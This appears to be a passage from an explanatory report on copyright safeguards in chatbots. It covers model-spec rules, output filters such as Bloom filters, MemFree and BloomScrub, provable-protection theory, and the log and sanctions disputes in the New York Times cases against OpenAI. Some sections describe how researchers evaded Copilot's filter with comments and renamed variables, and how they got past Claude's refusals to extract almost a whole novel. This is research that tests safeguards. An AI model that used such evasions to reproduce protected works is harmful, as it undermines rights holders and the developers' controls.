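When the user pastes in the lyrics, the model doesn't need to supply them from memory. Under the OpenAI document, the model should agree to limited requests to translate, summarize or otherwise transform text the user has supplied, even if it would normally be "restricted" content, and should assume that the user has the right to share it. The rationale is that someone who already has the text gains little that could do harm. OpenAI's examples involve drugs and private phone numbers, not copyright, but the rule on creators appears among the rules on restricted content, so ChatGPT should probably translate the song.

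The Model Spec permits this translation because the user pasted the lyrics. If the user had given only the title and asked for "Roar" in Spanish, ChatGPT would have had to recall the lyrics itself. The Model Spec does not let the model supply disallowed content from a title alone, and it treats a translation as equivalent to the original.

Claude's published rule doesn't mention translation. A Spanish version of English lyrics doesn't reproduce the English words, so Claude might agree to write one. But the rule also requires it to keep refusing "reworded versions" of a request it has declined, and a cautious model could treat the translation as one. Claude might therefore translate lyrics that a user pastes at the start of a conversation, but refuse if the user had asked for the chorus first.

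Whether a translation of lyrics is legal depends partly on how it is used. Copyright owners control translations as well as copies, so selling a Spanish version of "Roar" would require a license. A translation that helps one listener understand a song is much more likely to be fair use, but neither chatbot can tell what the user will do with it.

### Innocent requests

All three requests name the song or include its words, which a model can use to recognize a request for existing lyrics. The request for a song about Buddy Holly's death did neither, yet Claude responded with lyrics from Don McLean's "American Pie". Refusing every request for new lyrics would prevent songwriters from using the model to write original songs.

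In principle, a written rule still applies once the model starts writing, because both companies tell their models not to reproduce protected text, whatever the request. But to follow the rule, the model would have to recognize that the line it is about to write is someone else's. OpenAI concedes that pretraining doesn't teach this. Examples of refused requests don't teach it either, because the user has already identified the work in them.

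Developers could use the scoring step to address this problem by asking the model for thousands of new songs and stories, comparing the results with a collection of protected works, and giving a low score to any answer that copies one. That would discourage copying without relying on the wording of the request, but only for works in the collection and passages that appeared in the model's answers.

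Anthropic also has a classifier, a separate program that sorts conversations and can add a warning while Claude is in use. The published prompt lists an "ip_reminder" (IP presumably stands for intellectual property) among the messages the company may send to the model, but Anthropic does not explain there what triggers it. If the classifier reads only what users type, it would miss the Buddy Holly request, which contains nothing that belongs to McLean, so it would have to read what Claude writes to catch "American Pie".

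## Output filters

An output filter checks the model's answer instead of the user's request, so it could catch the lines from "American Pie". But it can match only what is in its index of protected or memorized text, and most designs look for exact wording.

### From a book to a blocked answer

A developer first decides what to index, such as a music publisher's catalogue, all the training data, or only passages that the model has reproduced in tests. A program then removes differences that shouldn't matter, such as capitalization and extra spaces, and cuts each text into overlapping sequences of equal length. In five-word sequences, *Pride and Prejudice* begins "it is a truth universally", "is a truth universally acknowledged", and "a truth universally acknowledged that". Because the sequences overlap, the filter can detect a copied passage wherever it starts, as soon as it is five words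 long.

A filter that blocks every five-word match would be too strict in practice, since ordinary writing is full of five-word phrases that someone has used before. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) describes an experimental filter that blocks ten-token matches, and even that would block "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog". Requiring a longer match lets more stock phrases through, but also more short quotations from protected works.

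As the model generates text, the filter joins each new token to the nine before it and looks up the ten-token sequence in the index. This adds almost no delay. Ippolito and colleagues ran 10,000 lookups in about 50 milliseconds on one processor core.

Chatbots usually display text as the model generates it. A filter that checks for matching ten-token sequences can't find a match until the tenth token, and by then the user may have read the first nine. The developer can either delay the display by a few words or let the start of a passage appear and then cut it off.

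When a filter finds a match, the simplest response is to end the answer. The software can also discard the answer and have the model generate another, but a model that assigns a memorized passage a probability close to 1 will likely produce it again. Other designs make the model choose a different next word or have a second model rewrite the copied text.

### The Bloom filter

Storing every sequence as text would take a lot of memory, so many designs use a Bloom filter, a data structure Burton Bloom described in 1970. It consists of a row of *m* bits, all starting at 0, and *k* hash functions. Each hash function turns a sequence of words into a position in the row. The position looks random but is always the same for a given sequence.

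To add a sequence to a Bloom filter, the program computes the sequence's *k* positions and sets those bits to 1. To check a sequence, it computes the positions again and looks at the bits. If any of them is 0, the sequence is not in the index. If all are 1, the sequence is probably in the index, but other sequences may have set those bits between them, causing a false alarm.

The false alarm rate depends on how full the row is. Adding *n* sequences sets a bit *kn* times, so the chance that a given bit is still 0 is about e^(−kn/m). A false alarm needs *k* bits that are all 1:

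false alarm rate ≈ (1 − e^(−kn/m))^k

In a Bloom filter with ten bits per sequence and seven hash functions, about 50.3% of the bits are 1, so the false-positive rate is 0.503⁷, or about 0.8%. A 100,000-word novel contains almost 100,000 ten-word sequences, so its filter would need about a million bits, or 125 kilobytes. An index of 200,000 such novels, about as many books as Books3 holds, would take 25 gigabytes.

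A false-alarm rate of 0.8% is too high if every alarm blocks an answer, because an answer that needs a thousand lookups would set off about eight. The developer can instead require three hits in a row. If false alarms are independent, the chance that three particular lookups all give one is about one in two million. However, a copied passage then has to run for twelve words instead of ten before the filter acts.

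In real text, hits are not independent, because the same sequence gives the same result every time. If three accidental hits fall together in a standard medical disclaimer, the filter will block every answer that contains it. Such runs are rare, since hash functions scatter neighboring sequences to unrelated positions even when they share nine words out of ten.

Real matches with text that nobody owns are a bigger problem, because they do occur consecutively. If an indexed article includes the twelve-word name of a statute, an answer that gives its full name will produce three overlapping ten-word matches in a row.

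Ippolito and colleagues measured this by running the reference answers for standard language tests through their filter. In summaries of US legislation, 3% of the sequences matched. The filter's false alarm rate was about 1%, so most of these matches were probably genuine. They included parts of names such as the Congressional Budget and Impoundment Control Act of 1974. About 89% of the summaries contained at least one match. In one set of Russian answers, 43% of the sequences matched. The model's vocabulary was designed for English and splits a Russian word into many tokens, so a ten-token sequence may cover only a word or two.

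### OpenAI's filter

In its September 2026 brief, OpenAI describes its filter as a "fail-safe" behind its other measures. The filter screens ChatGPT's text with a Bloom filter as the model generates it. OpenAI says it can't feasibly compare every output with the hundreds of billions or trillions of words in its training data, so it ran internal tests to find sequences that its models were especially likely to regurgitate, and indexed those.

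A company that runs data centers could hold a full index of its training data in memory. At ten bits each, ten trillion sequences would take 12.5 terabytes. But the index would contain every idiom, statute and Bible verse in the training data, so the filter would constantly interrupt ordinary answers. OpenAI's smaller index should cause fewer interruptions, though models regurgitate the Gettysburg Address as readily as a bestseller, so someone has to remove the texts that anyone may copy. The brief's account of the filter does not mention this step, the length of the sequences, the size of the index or what a user gets after a match.

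An index that comes from tests can only be as good as the tests. If OpenAI's testers used only short prompts, they would miss most of a novel like *Beloved*, which Llama 3.1 70B continued far better from long ones. They would also have to repeat the tests for each new model, since models memorize different passages. Obscure authors are probably at a disadvantage, because a tester is more likely to try *A Game of Thrones* than a novel that sold 3,000 copies. (The obscure novel is also less likely to be in the weights.)

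The index would not help with paragraphs that ChatGPT copies from a news article it has just fetched, since no earlier test could have found them. A developer would need a separate check that compares the answer with the article.

A developer could instead index every protected book it can get. That would cover passages nobody has tested, but the developer would need lawful copies of all those books and would have to track which ones it has licensed. Removing a book would also require rebuilding the filter, because several sequences may share a bit, and setting the book's bits back to 0 would make the filter miss other sequences.

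Outsiders can study such a filter only through its effects. *Exploring Memorization and Copyright Violation in Frontier LLMs* (2024), which tested GPT and Claude models on New York Times articles, had to exclude answers that a refusal or an output filter had blocked. Logs from before the filter would give a better comparison. In March 2026 a judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million such logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

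### GitHub Copilot's filter

Copilot, from Microsoft-owned GitHub, suggests code as a programmer types. Its filter compares each suggestion with all the public code on GitHub, whether or not the model has memorized it. The first version blocked matches of 150 characters or more, ignoring spaces, according to GitHub's *Preview* (2022). That is a few lines of code, or about 25 words of English.

According to GitHub's documentation, the current filter checks a suggestion together with the surrounding code, about 150 characters in total. Many suggestions are only one line long, so if the filter checked them alone, a programmer could accept a copied function line by line without any line reaching the threshold.

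If a user selects "Block", Copilot does not show suggestions that match or nearly match public code, although GitHub doesn't define a near match. If the user selects "Allow", Copilot shows them and lists the repositories that contain the code, with their licenses. A plain Bloom filter could not produce that list because it doesn't record which text set its bits. Listing sources suits open-source code, which people may usually copy if they follow the license, but a credit would do little for a music publisher if a chatbot printed a song's full lyrics.

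When GitHub (2023) announced the list of sources, it said the system had to search billions of files within 10 to 20 milliseconds and that fewer than 1% of suggestions matched public code. Matches were very rare inside an existing program, where the model has a lot of specific code to build on, and far more common in an empty or nearly empty file. Many matching fragments appeared in dozens or hundreds of repositories, sometimes under conflicting licenses, so it was often unclear whom to credit.

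GitHub rebuilds the index every few months. The index doesn't cover private repositories, code on other websites, or public code added since the last update.

Business customers have a strong reason to choose "Block". GitHub takes legal responsibility for lawsuits over Copilot's suggestions only if the customer has blocked matching code, according to Microsoft's *Explore contractual protections in GitHub Copilot and disabling matching public code*. But Copilot's coding agent, which carries out programming tasks on its own, can't block matches and only highlights them in a log, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026). An agent that starts a project from scratch will write many new files, where GitHub found the most matches.

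### Near-copies

Ippolito and colleagues tested Copilot's filter in 2022 with a famous function from the video game *Quake* that quickly calculates one divided by a square root. When they typed the first lines of the function, the filter stopped Copilot from completing it. They then put a "#" in front of each line, which marks a comment in Python, and Copilot wrote out the whole function as comments. When they gave the variables French names, it produced the same code with French names.

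Copilot's output also got past the filter when nobody was trying to evade it. Given the start of widely copied text, such as a standard software license, Copilot sometimes continued it with a misspelling, a changed capital letter or spaces in place of tabs, and the filter found no match. GitHub has since updated the filter, so these failures may no longer occur.

Some disguises for copied text are easy to catch. A filter that ignores capitals, punctuation and spaces would catch a lyric written in capital letters, but not copied code with French variable names. A developer can't list every possible disguise in advance.

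The researchers also built their own filter, MemFree, to find out what happens when exact blocking works almost perfectly. Before the model picks a token, MemFree checks whether that token would complete a ten-token sequence in an index of the training data. If so, it sets the token's probability to zero and the model picks another. The researchers used the open GPT-Neo models, whose training data is public, and indexed only sequences that appeared at least ten times. The filter took up 1.6 gigabytes, whereas indexing every sequence would have taken 40.5.

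"Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy" tested MemFree, a filter that blocks token sequences found in an index of the training data. The largest model was given the first 50 tokens of 30,000 passages from its training data. Without MemFree, it continued more than 12,000 of them word for word for another 50 tokens. With MemFree, it did so for four, which were not in the index because each appeared fewer than ten times in the training data.

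But many of the new continuations were still close to the originals. The model might write "&" for "and", or change a comma, and then return to the memorized text. MemFree's rule requires it to change only one token in ten, so it could reproduce 45 tokens of a 50-token passage in their original places. That is within the five changes that Cooper, Lemley and colleagues allowed when they counted near-verbatim extraction.

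A model can evade the filter without intending to, because the rest of the memorized passage is often still the most probable continuation after a forced change. Forcing more changes would break up the passage further, but it would also damage a larger number of ordinary sentences.

### Rewriting the copied part

BloomScrub, described in *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), avoids this problem by waiting for a complete answer and then having a model rewrite the copied parts. To find those parts, it indexes every 25-character sequence of the protected texts in a Bloom filter. When several sequences in a row match, each starting one character after the last, the program joins them into one quotation, so ten matches in a row make a quotation of 34 characters.

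If any quotation is too long, the program gives a second language model the answer and a list of the quotations to reword. The program checks the new version and repeats the process if necessary. If a long quotation remains after a fixed number of attempts, the program can refuse to answer.

To test this, researchers trained a small Llama model further on 28,000 New York Times articles, then had it continue each article from its opening. The table shows how many continuations contained a long exact quotation from any of the articles, and how well the system could still answer questions about their facts.

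| Safeguard | Quotation over 50 characters | Quotation over 100 characters | Score on factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 20.0% | 47.9% |
| System prompt | 63.7% | 20.0% | 44.2% |
| MemFree | 33.4% | 0.7% | 45.0% |
| BloomScrub, without refusals | 10.9% | 0.0% | 47.8% |

The system prompt instruction made almost no difference to copying, though a large commercial model would probably follow it better than a small one that has just been trained on the articles it is told not to copy.

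Many of the quotations that BloomScrub left in place contained long names. "The Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints" alone is over 50 characters, and a writer can't reasonably reword it. MemFree would force the model to get such a name wrong. With refusals switched on, BloomScrub eliminated quotations over 50 characters, but the answers became less relevant because some were now refusals.

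Rewriting may introduce mistakes. On a second set of articles, from CNN and the Daily Mail, the score for avoiding false information fell from 2.9 to 2.5 out of 5. The user also has to wait, because the program can't rewrite an answer until the model has finished it.

Zhang and colleagues call the method "certified" because a Bloom filter never misses a sequence it holds. The certificate covers quotations that match the indexed texts exactly, ignoring case, spacing and punctuation. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't cover close paraphrase, which courts can also treat as copying. BloomScrub may even produce close paraphrase, since its second model has to reword text while keeping the meaning.

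### A guarantee without an index

Near access-freeness is an attempt to define safe output mathematically, without listing protected passages. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) bases the definition on the legal rule that a plaintiff has to show the defendant had access to the work, because two poets who independently write the same poem have not copied each other. The definition therefore compares the real model with a "safe" model that never trained on the work.

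A model is *k*-near access-free if, for every prompt and every protected work, no output is more than 2^k times as likely as it would be from the safe model. It follows that:

P(model copies the work) ≤ 2^k × P(safe model copies the work)

Suppose the safe model has a one in 10³⁰ chance of producing a particular page of a novel by accident. If *k* is 10, the real model's chance is at most about a thousand times higher, or one in 10²⁷, which is still so small that nobody would ever see the page.

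Training a separate safe model for every book would take too much computation, so Vyas and colleagues split the training data into halves, with each work in only one half, and train one model on each. For any work, one of the two models is safe. A combined model then gives each possible output the lower of its two probabilities, scaled up so that the total is 1. If one model has memorized a poem and produces it half the time, and the other never does, the lower probability is zero and the combined model never produces it. The value of *k* depends on how much the two models differ. If half of their probability falls on different outputs, scaling doubles the lower probabilities. No output is then more than twice as likely as it is under the safe model, so *k* is at most 1.

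Another version works as an output filter. A model trained on all the data writes a draft, and the program calculates how likely the same draft would be from each of two other models, trained on separate halves of the data. If either probability is far lower than the first model's, the draft probably depends on something that appeared in only one half, and the program rejects it.

The method's weak point is its assumption that each work appears in only one half of the training data. A famous paragraph appears on hundreds of websites, so both models would memorize it and neither would be safe. Vyas and colleagues suggest grouping related texts before the split and extend the method to works that appear several times. The method is still least reliable for the widely quoted passages that models memorize best, unless the developer finds nearly all the duplicates first.

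*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) proved that a model can satisfy the definition and still let users copy its training data word for word. The guarantee covers one prompt at a time. Each answer may reveal up to *k* bits of information about a protected work, so a user who sends enough prompts can piece together the whole text, however small *k* is.

The combined model can also fail on a single prompt. Copyright doesn't protect ideas, so a user may ask for a rhyming book of advice about going out into the world and facing fear and loneliness. Cohen constructed a case in which the model responds to such a request with Dr. Seuss's *Oh, the Places You'll Go!* The two underlying models differ so much on that prompt that *k* becomes too large to be useful.

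Cohen designed both models to fail, so the proofs expose a gap in the definition but don't show that ordinary models behave this way. He accepts that the method may give useful protection in practice.

Cohen recounts a more basic legal objection from Katherine Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, who argue that a developer that copied a work can't defend itself by showing that it might have produced the same text without that copy. Vyas and colleagues left open whether courts would accept their standard, which applies only to outputs. A model could store its entire training set and still be near access-free if it never produced the text. That would not satisfy the Munich court that found nine songs in OpenAI's weights.

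Cohen's alternative protects people who use a model carefully. A user who would almost certainly not copy a work when using a model that never trained on it should almost never copy it when using the real model. He proves that a model can meet this standard through differential privacy, which adds random noise during training so that no single text has much effect on the model. But the proof requires that at most one training text draws on any given protected work, and the guarantee weakens in proportion to the number of protected works. Cohen therefore describes the result as mostly of theoretical interest.

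## How much protected text deployed systems still produce

The most direct evidence of how often a commercial chatbot copies protected text in ordinary use comes from the New York cases against OpenAI, in which the plaintiffs won court orders for millions of real ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI's expert searched 20 million of them and found 24 word-for-word copies from the news plaintiffs' articles and 14 exact or nearly exact copies from the novelists' books. The news plaintiffs say OpenAI spoiled that sample, and they want the judge to exclude it. Academic researchers tested commercial models themselves and extracted almost all of a Harry Potter novel from one.

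### A hundred examples and a "rare bug"

When the New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, it attached a hundred examples of GPT-4 continuing Times articles nearly word for word. The exhibit includes only successful attempts, so nobody can calculate from it how often GPT-4 reproduces articles. A hundred copies from two hundred prompts would point to a serious failure of OpenAI's safeguards, but a hundred from a million prompts would not.

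OpenAI (2024) answered in a blog post twelve days later, calling regurgitation a "rare bug" and saying it was working to bring the rate to zero. It said the Times had apparently put long excerpts into its prompts, and had either told the model to regurgitate or picked its examples from many attempts. It added that the articles were years old and had spread to several other websites. Such articles were probably easier to extract than most of what the Times has published.

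OpenAI and the New York Times were still arguing about the prompts in March 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026), OpenAI asked the court for the prompts and outputs behind the exhibit and for permission to question the consultant who worked on it.

Judge Sidney Stein now hears the New York Times' case against OpenAI and Microsoft together with suits by the Daily News and seven sister papers, the Center for Investigative Reporting, The Intercept, the digital publisher Ziff Davis, and the Authors Guild. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rules on disputes over evidence. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) reports that the Times, OpenAI and Microsoft all filed their main arguments on September 4, 2026.

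According to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*, the two sides' records "barely overlap". OpenAI counted 24 copies in what ChatGPT gave users across 20 million chats, while the publishers counted 10.8 million articles that OpenAI had copied. A perfect output filter would have eliminated the 24 copies without changing the publishers' count. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that Stein had not ruled by November 2.

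### What the experts counted

The figures below come from OpenAI's briefs in the news cases (*Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities*, 2026) and the Authors Guild case. They include results from the plaintiffs' experts, but OpenAI chose which of those results to report.

| Works | Who counted | What they searched or tried | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | OpenAI's expert | 20 million ChatGPT conversations | 24 verbatim copies (0.00012%) |
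| News | Experts for the Times and Daily News | ChatGPT conversations | 0.00011% |
| News | Expert for Ziff Davis | ChatGPT conversations | 0.00002% |
| News | Expert for the Center for Investigative Reporting | ChatGPT conversations | 0.000008% |
| News | Expert for The Intercept | ChatGPT conversations | 0.000002% |
| News | OpenAI's expert | Prompts about 710 random articles, giving over 68,000 answers | No copies |
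| News | OpenAI's expert | Over 9,400 prompts designed to force copying from 19 articles | On average 2.3% of an article's text |
| News | Experts for the Times, Daily News and Ziff Davis | Over 250 million prompts designed to force copying | Parts of under 2.6% of works; on average under 4.4% of each of those |
| Books | OpenAI's expert | The same 20 million conversations | 14 verbatim or near-verbatim copies (0.00007%) |
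| Books | The authors' side | 108 million ChatGPT conversations | 31 copies (0.00003%) |
| Books | The authors' expert | Over 5.3 million prompts, nearly all containing passages from the books | Longest copy 1,899 words, or 0.62% of *A Game of Thrones* |

OpenAI's 24 news copies amount to about one in every 830,000 conversations, and the Times and Daily News experts found almost the same rate. The Intercept's expert must have searched more than 20 million conversations, because one copy in 20 million would already be a rate of 0.000005%.

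Most of the copies were short. The longest from news articles were 29 and 43 words. Of the 14 copies from books, 12 had 32 words or fewer, and the other two had 67 and 122. OpenAI says no copy exceeded 0.017% of a book, but it probably misplaced the decimal point. The 122-word copy would have to come from a book of more than 700,000 words, and *A Game of Thrones* has roughly 300,000. If OpenAI meant 0.17%, the book would have about 72,000 words, an ordinary length for a novel.

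Because the sample contained so few copies of news text, a second random sample of 20 million conversations could easily contain 18, or 30, even if ChatGPT behaved the same way.

The prompting experiments avoid that problem because the experts control the requests. OpenAI's expert collected nearly a hundred answers for each of 710 randomly chosen articles and found no copies. Random selection favors OpenAI, though, because most newspaper articles never spread across the web as the Times's hundred examples did. The expert also tried about 500 prompts per article that were meant to force copying, and recovered 2.3% of the text on average, or about 18 words of an 800-word story.

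The plaintiffs' experts used GPT models that the public can't use, and settings that OpenAI offers only to software developers. OpenAI presents their results as a failure, but if the Times, the Daily News and Ziff Davis own most of the 10.8 million works, a share just under 2.6% could be as many as 280,000 articles. On average, the models would have reproduced at most about 35 words of an 800-word story. Some of those fragments may be stock phrases that any fluent model would produce, and a fragment of that length couldn't replace the article.

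OpenAI compares the 4.4% with the 16% of a book that researchers recovered in the *Google Books* case. The comparison favors OpenAI because 4.4% is an average, while 16% was the most anyone recovered from a single book. The brief does not include the highest percentage recovered from a single news article.

### Why the two sides read the counts differently

A low rate of copying can still produce many copies if enough people use the product. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, a running account of the case on its website, that more than a billion people use its models each week. If each of them had one ChatGPT conversation a week, a rate of one copy per 830,000 conversations would produce about 1,200 copies of the plaintiffs' news text a week, or more than 60,000 a year.

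Whether the rate or the total matters more depends on the legal question. OpenAI stresses the rate because fair use depends partly on market harm, and a 29-word fragment that might appear in one chat out of 830,000 is unlikely to make anyone cancel a newspaper subscription. But a plaintiff who sues over particular outputs can win with only a few, however rare they are.

The rate also depends on what people ask for. The 20 million conversations include those about spreadsheets or birthday speeches, most of which give ChatGPT no reason to quote a newspaper. Few users are likely to want the Times articles at issue. OpenAI says more than 95% of them were published before it was founded in 2015, and two-thirds before 1981.

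Suppose one conversation in 10,000 concerns one of the plaintiffs' articles, and all the copies occur in those conversations. The overall rate of one in 830,000 would then mean one copy in every 83 relevant conversations. A low overall rate can therefore result from good safeguards, from a lack of interest in old articles, or from both.

#### Before and after the filter

Conversations from before OpenAI introduced its output filter could help distinguish between those explanations. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million of them. The authors' side probably searched both these and the 20 million sample, because it searched 108 million conversations, exactly the sum of the two.

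If the authors' 31 copies include the 14 that OpenAI's expert found, the conversations from before the filter contained only 17, or about one in five million. That rate is lower than in the sample, though we would expect it to be higher if the filter had made a large difference. But the subtraction is only a rough guide, since the two sides may have counted near-copies differently. The earlier conversations may also involve older models that had memorized less, and OpenAI says it was already training its models to refuse such requests.

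#### Memorized or fetched

ChatGPT can also copy an article it has just found on the web. According to OpenAI, its browsing service turns a user's question into a search query, gets results from Microsoft's Bing, and picks out relevant excerpts from web pages. The model then writes an answer with links to its sources. Users don't see the excerpts, and OpenAI says the model limits how many words from any one source can appear in the answer.

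OpenAI's output filter covers only memorized text, not text fetched from the web. OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post that it withdrew a ChatGPT feature in July 2023 after learning that the feature could reproduce current web content in unintended ways.

The news plaintiffs also sue over copies that OpenAI makes while browsing, whether or not users see any of the text. OpenAI says that more than 96% of these alleged copies were short snippets in Bing's search results, and that it never requested the articles themselves. A search of ChatGPT's answers would miss such copies.

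The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, agrees in a brief supporting neither side that training was probably fair use, but argues that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not, according to Rijo. OpenAI replies that its browsing service extracts facts, which nobody owns, and that publishers can block it. It says the Times waited nearly a year to block the service's web crawler and did not add a stricter block on its own servers until April 2024. Publishers can apply this safeguard themselves, but it also removes their articles, and the links that come with them, from the service's answers.

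#### Which product, which model, which kind of copying

All 20 million conversations come from the consumer version of ChatGPT. Other companies build products on the same models through OpenAI's application programming interface (API), which offers settings that ChatGPT users don't have. Experiments with those settings may reveal something about those products, though OpenAI can fairly object that the experiments reveal little about ChatGPT. Nobody has a comparable count of real API conversations, and the news plaintiffs allege that OpenAI destroyed nearly all the logs of those conversations.

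The counts also cover older models. OpenAI lists seven models at issue in the authors' case, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o mini, and has since replaced them in ChatGPT with newer ones.

Finally, a search for matching words can't find a detailed summary. By OpenAI's account, the authors concede that ChatGPT doesn't give users complete copies or excerpts of their books. In its answers, they object to summaries and outlines. Banner Witcoff's *Authors' Copyright Battle Against OpenAI Survives Motion to Dismiss* reports that in October 2025 Stein refused to dismiss their claim that ChatGPT's outputs infringe. The 14 copies provide very little evidence about that claim.

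### The fight over the logs

The plaintiffs could not check OpenAI's "rare bug" claim without the company's records of what ChatGPT had written. OpenAI routinely deletes some of those records and compresses others for storage. In January 2025 the news plaintiffs asked Magistrate Judge Ona Wang to order OpenAI to keep the conversations that contained their content. OpenAI replied that it had no existing way to identify those conversations.

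On May 13, 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to start keeping all ChatGPT output it would otherwise delete. The order affected many people who had nothing to do with the case. Someone who had asked ChatGPT about an illness and then deleted the conversation would reasonably expect it to be gone, but OpenAI now had to keep a copy. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the demand "an inappropriate request that sets a bad precedent". OpenAI says the Times also demanded 1.4 billion conversations that month.

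OpenAI and the plaintiffs agreed in October 2025 to end OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order*, 2025). According to TechRound, the news plaintiffs could still use the logs OpenAI had already saved, except those of users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK.

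#### Twenty million conversations

Meanwhile, the news plaintiffs had sought a sample of 120 million conversations from December 2022 through November 2024, but accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million as a first step. OpenAI then resisted handing over all 20 million. In November 2025, Wang ordered the company to remove details that could identify users and produce the full sample, Law360 reported.

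In a letter that month, the News Plaintiffs (2025) called OpenAI's concern for its users "simply a pretext" for withholding evidence. In a December filing, OpenAI (2025) objected that the scale of the disclosure was disproportionate to the needs of the case. It noted that Wang herself had called the privacy concerns "sincere". Stein upheld her order on January 5, 2026.

Both sides had a point. Removing names doesn't always make a conversation anonymous, since people tell chatbots about their jobs, families and health. But if OpenAI had withheld the logs, the court would have had to rely on OpenAI's account of how often ChatGPT copied the plaintiffs' work.

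OpenAI first delivered the sample in December 2025, after software blacked out more than 19 billion pieces of text, nearly a thousand per conversation. Wang called the result "unusable". OpenAI delivered a version with fewer redactions on January 22, 2026, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. The plaintiffs say it still hides many of their names and web addresses, which makes their material harder to find.

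#### Project Giraffe

In late January 2026, the plaintiffs' lawyers questioned Vincent Monaco, an OpenAI employee who testified on the company's behalf. They soon asked for another set of ChatGPT conversations that OpenAI had used in its own research. On March 9, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the 88 million conversations from before the filter. She put off deciding the plaintiffs' first request for sanctions, according to Bloomberg Law. She later ordered a second round of questioning, finding that Monaco had been poorly prepared and that OpenAI's objections had obstructed the first round.

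That second session, in April, produced most of what is publicly known about an internal program called Project Giraffe. The account comes from the sanctions motion that the News Plaintiffs (2026) filed on July 9, and black bars cover much of the testimony. They allege the following:

- OpenAI began the work in May 2022, six months before it released ChatGPT, and it led to a filter that could block copied text.
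- By June 2023, staff had collected 78 million ChatGPT conversations and removed personal details from them.
- They built tools to search the training data for the plaintiffs' articles, keeping the passages that a model was likely to regurgitate and discarding the rest.
- They ran tests on the conversations in May and June 2023, shortly after the Times had written to OpenAI about its use of Times articles, and ran more in 2024.

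The alleged sorting of passages fits OpenAI's own account of how it built its filter's index. The plaintiffs care about Project Giraffe mainly because of what OpenAI told the court. In May 2025 Monaco declared that OpenAI had no mechanism for searching a large set of logs for specific content and would have to design one. The plaintiffs call that false and also say that OpenAI searched its API logs for the Times's hundred examples soon after the lawsuit began.

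OpenAI's lawyers told Wang that the Giraffe analysis addressed "a different question", though one "closely related" to what the plaintiffs wanted to know. In May 2026 OpenAI said the 78 million conversations had been available for the plaintiffs to inspect since April 2025. The plaintiffs reply that OpenAI either hid the data among its training files or didn't know it was there.

#### The request for sanctions

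The plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of deleting billions of conversations after the Times sued, including some that Wang had ordered it to keep. They say it compressed tens of billions more, which made them unsearchable. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports that Steven Lieberman, a lawyer for the Daily News, accused OpenAI of "hiding and destroying evidence".

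Part of the motion concerns the sample of 20 million conversations. OpenAI replaced more than a million of the chosen conversations because it had deleted them, and another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error. The plaintiffs say this left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had searched the web, where copying from current articles would appear.

Copying would probably still be rare even if the replacement had badly skewed the results. If the roughly 1.7 million missing conversations had contained copies at ten times the rate in the rest, OpenAI's expert would have found about 43 copies of news text instead of 24. That is one in about 470,000 conversations. The missing logs could matter more for questions that depend on a few examples, such as whether ChatGPT ever gave a user most of a paywalled article.

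OpenAI responded on August 14 to the news plaintiffs' motion for discovery sanctions. It said the motion was based on routine practices in a heavily contested case and on a mischaracterization of events, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026). It also accused the plaintiffs of trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'*.

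The plaintiffs want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample of 20 million logs for any purpose. If the court agrees, OpenAI could no longer cite the 24 copies of news text. The plaintiffs also want the court to declare that the logs contain, or would have contained, "substantial and systematic" regurgitation, and to tell the jury so. This declaration would bind the jury as a penalty for withholding evidence. It would not measure how often ChatGPT copied text, and it would conflict with the rates that OpenAI attributes to the plaintiffs' own experts.

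OpenAI's website listed no decision on the motion in late November 2026. It listed a smaller victory for OpenAI in October, when the plaintiffs withdrew a study after the court granted OpenAI's motion to strike it. OpenAI had complained that the plaintiffs' lawyers did not disclose that they had funded the study.

### Whole books from commercial models

Academic researchers can measure how much text a determined person could extract, even without OpenAI's logs. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, January 2026) reports tests of four commercial models. The researchers gave each model a short phrase from the start of a book and tried to get the rest. Two of the models continued the text when asked, and the researchers had to get around the safeguards of the other two. The table shows how much of the first Harry Potter book they recovered, counting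 only long passages that matched the original nearly word for word.

| Model | Developer | Continued the text when asked? | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | No | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | Yes | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | xAI | Yes | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | No | 4.0% |

These percentages don't rank the four companies' safeguards, because the researchers used different settings for each model, choosing the ones that recovered the most text. They also tested the models through APIs, and the companies' consumer apps may have had further protection. Harry Potter is an extreme case, which Llama 3.1 70B had also memorized. Extraction did not always succeed, and all four developers have since released newer models.

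Claude's safeguards failed almost completely once the researchers had got past its first refusal, and it reproduced nearly a whole novel. If Anthropic was running the untested filter from the *Bartz* case on the API during these experiments, the filter did not prevent this.

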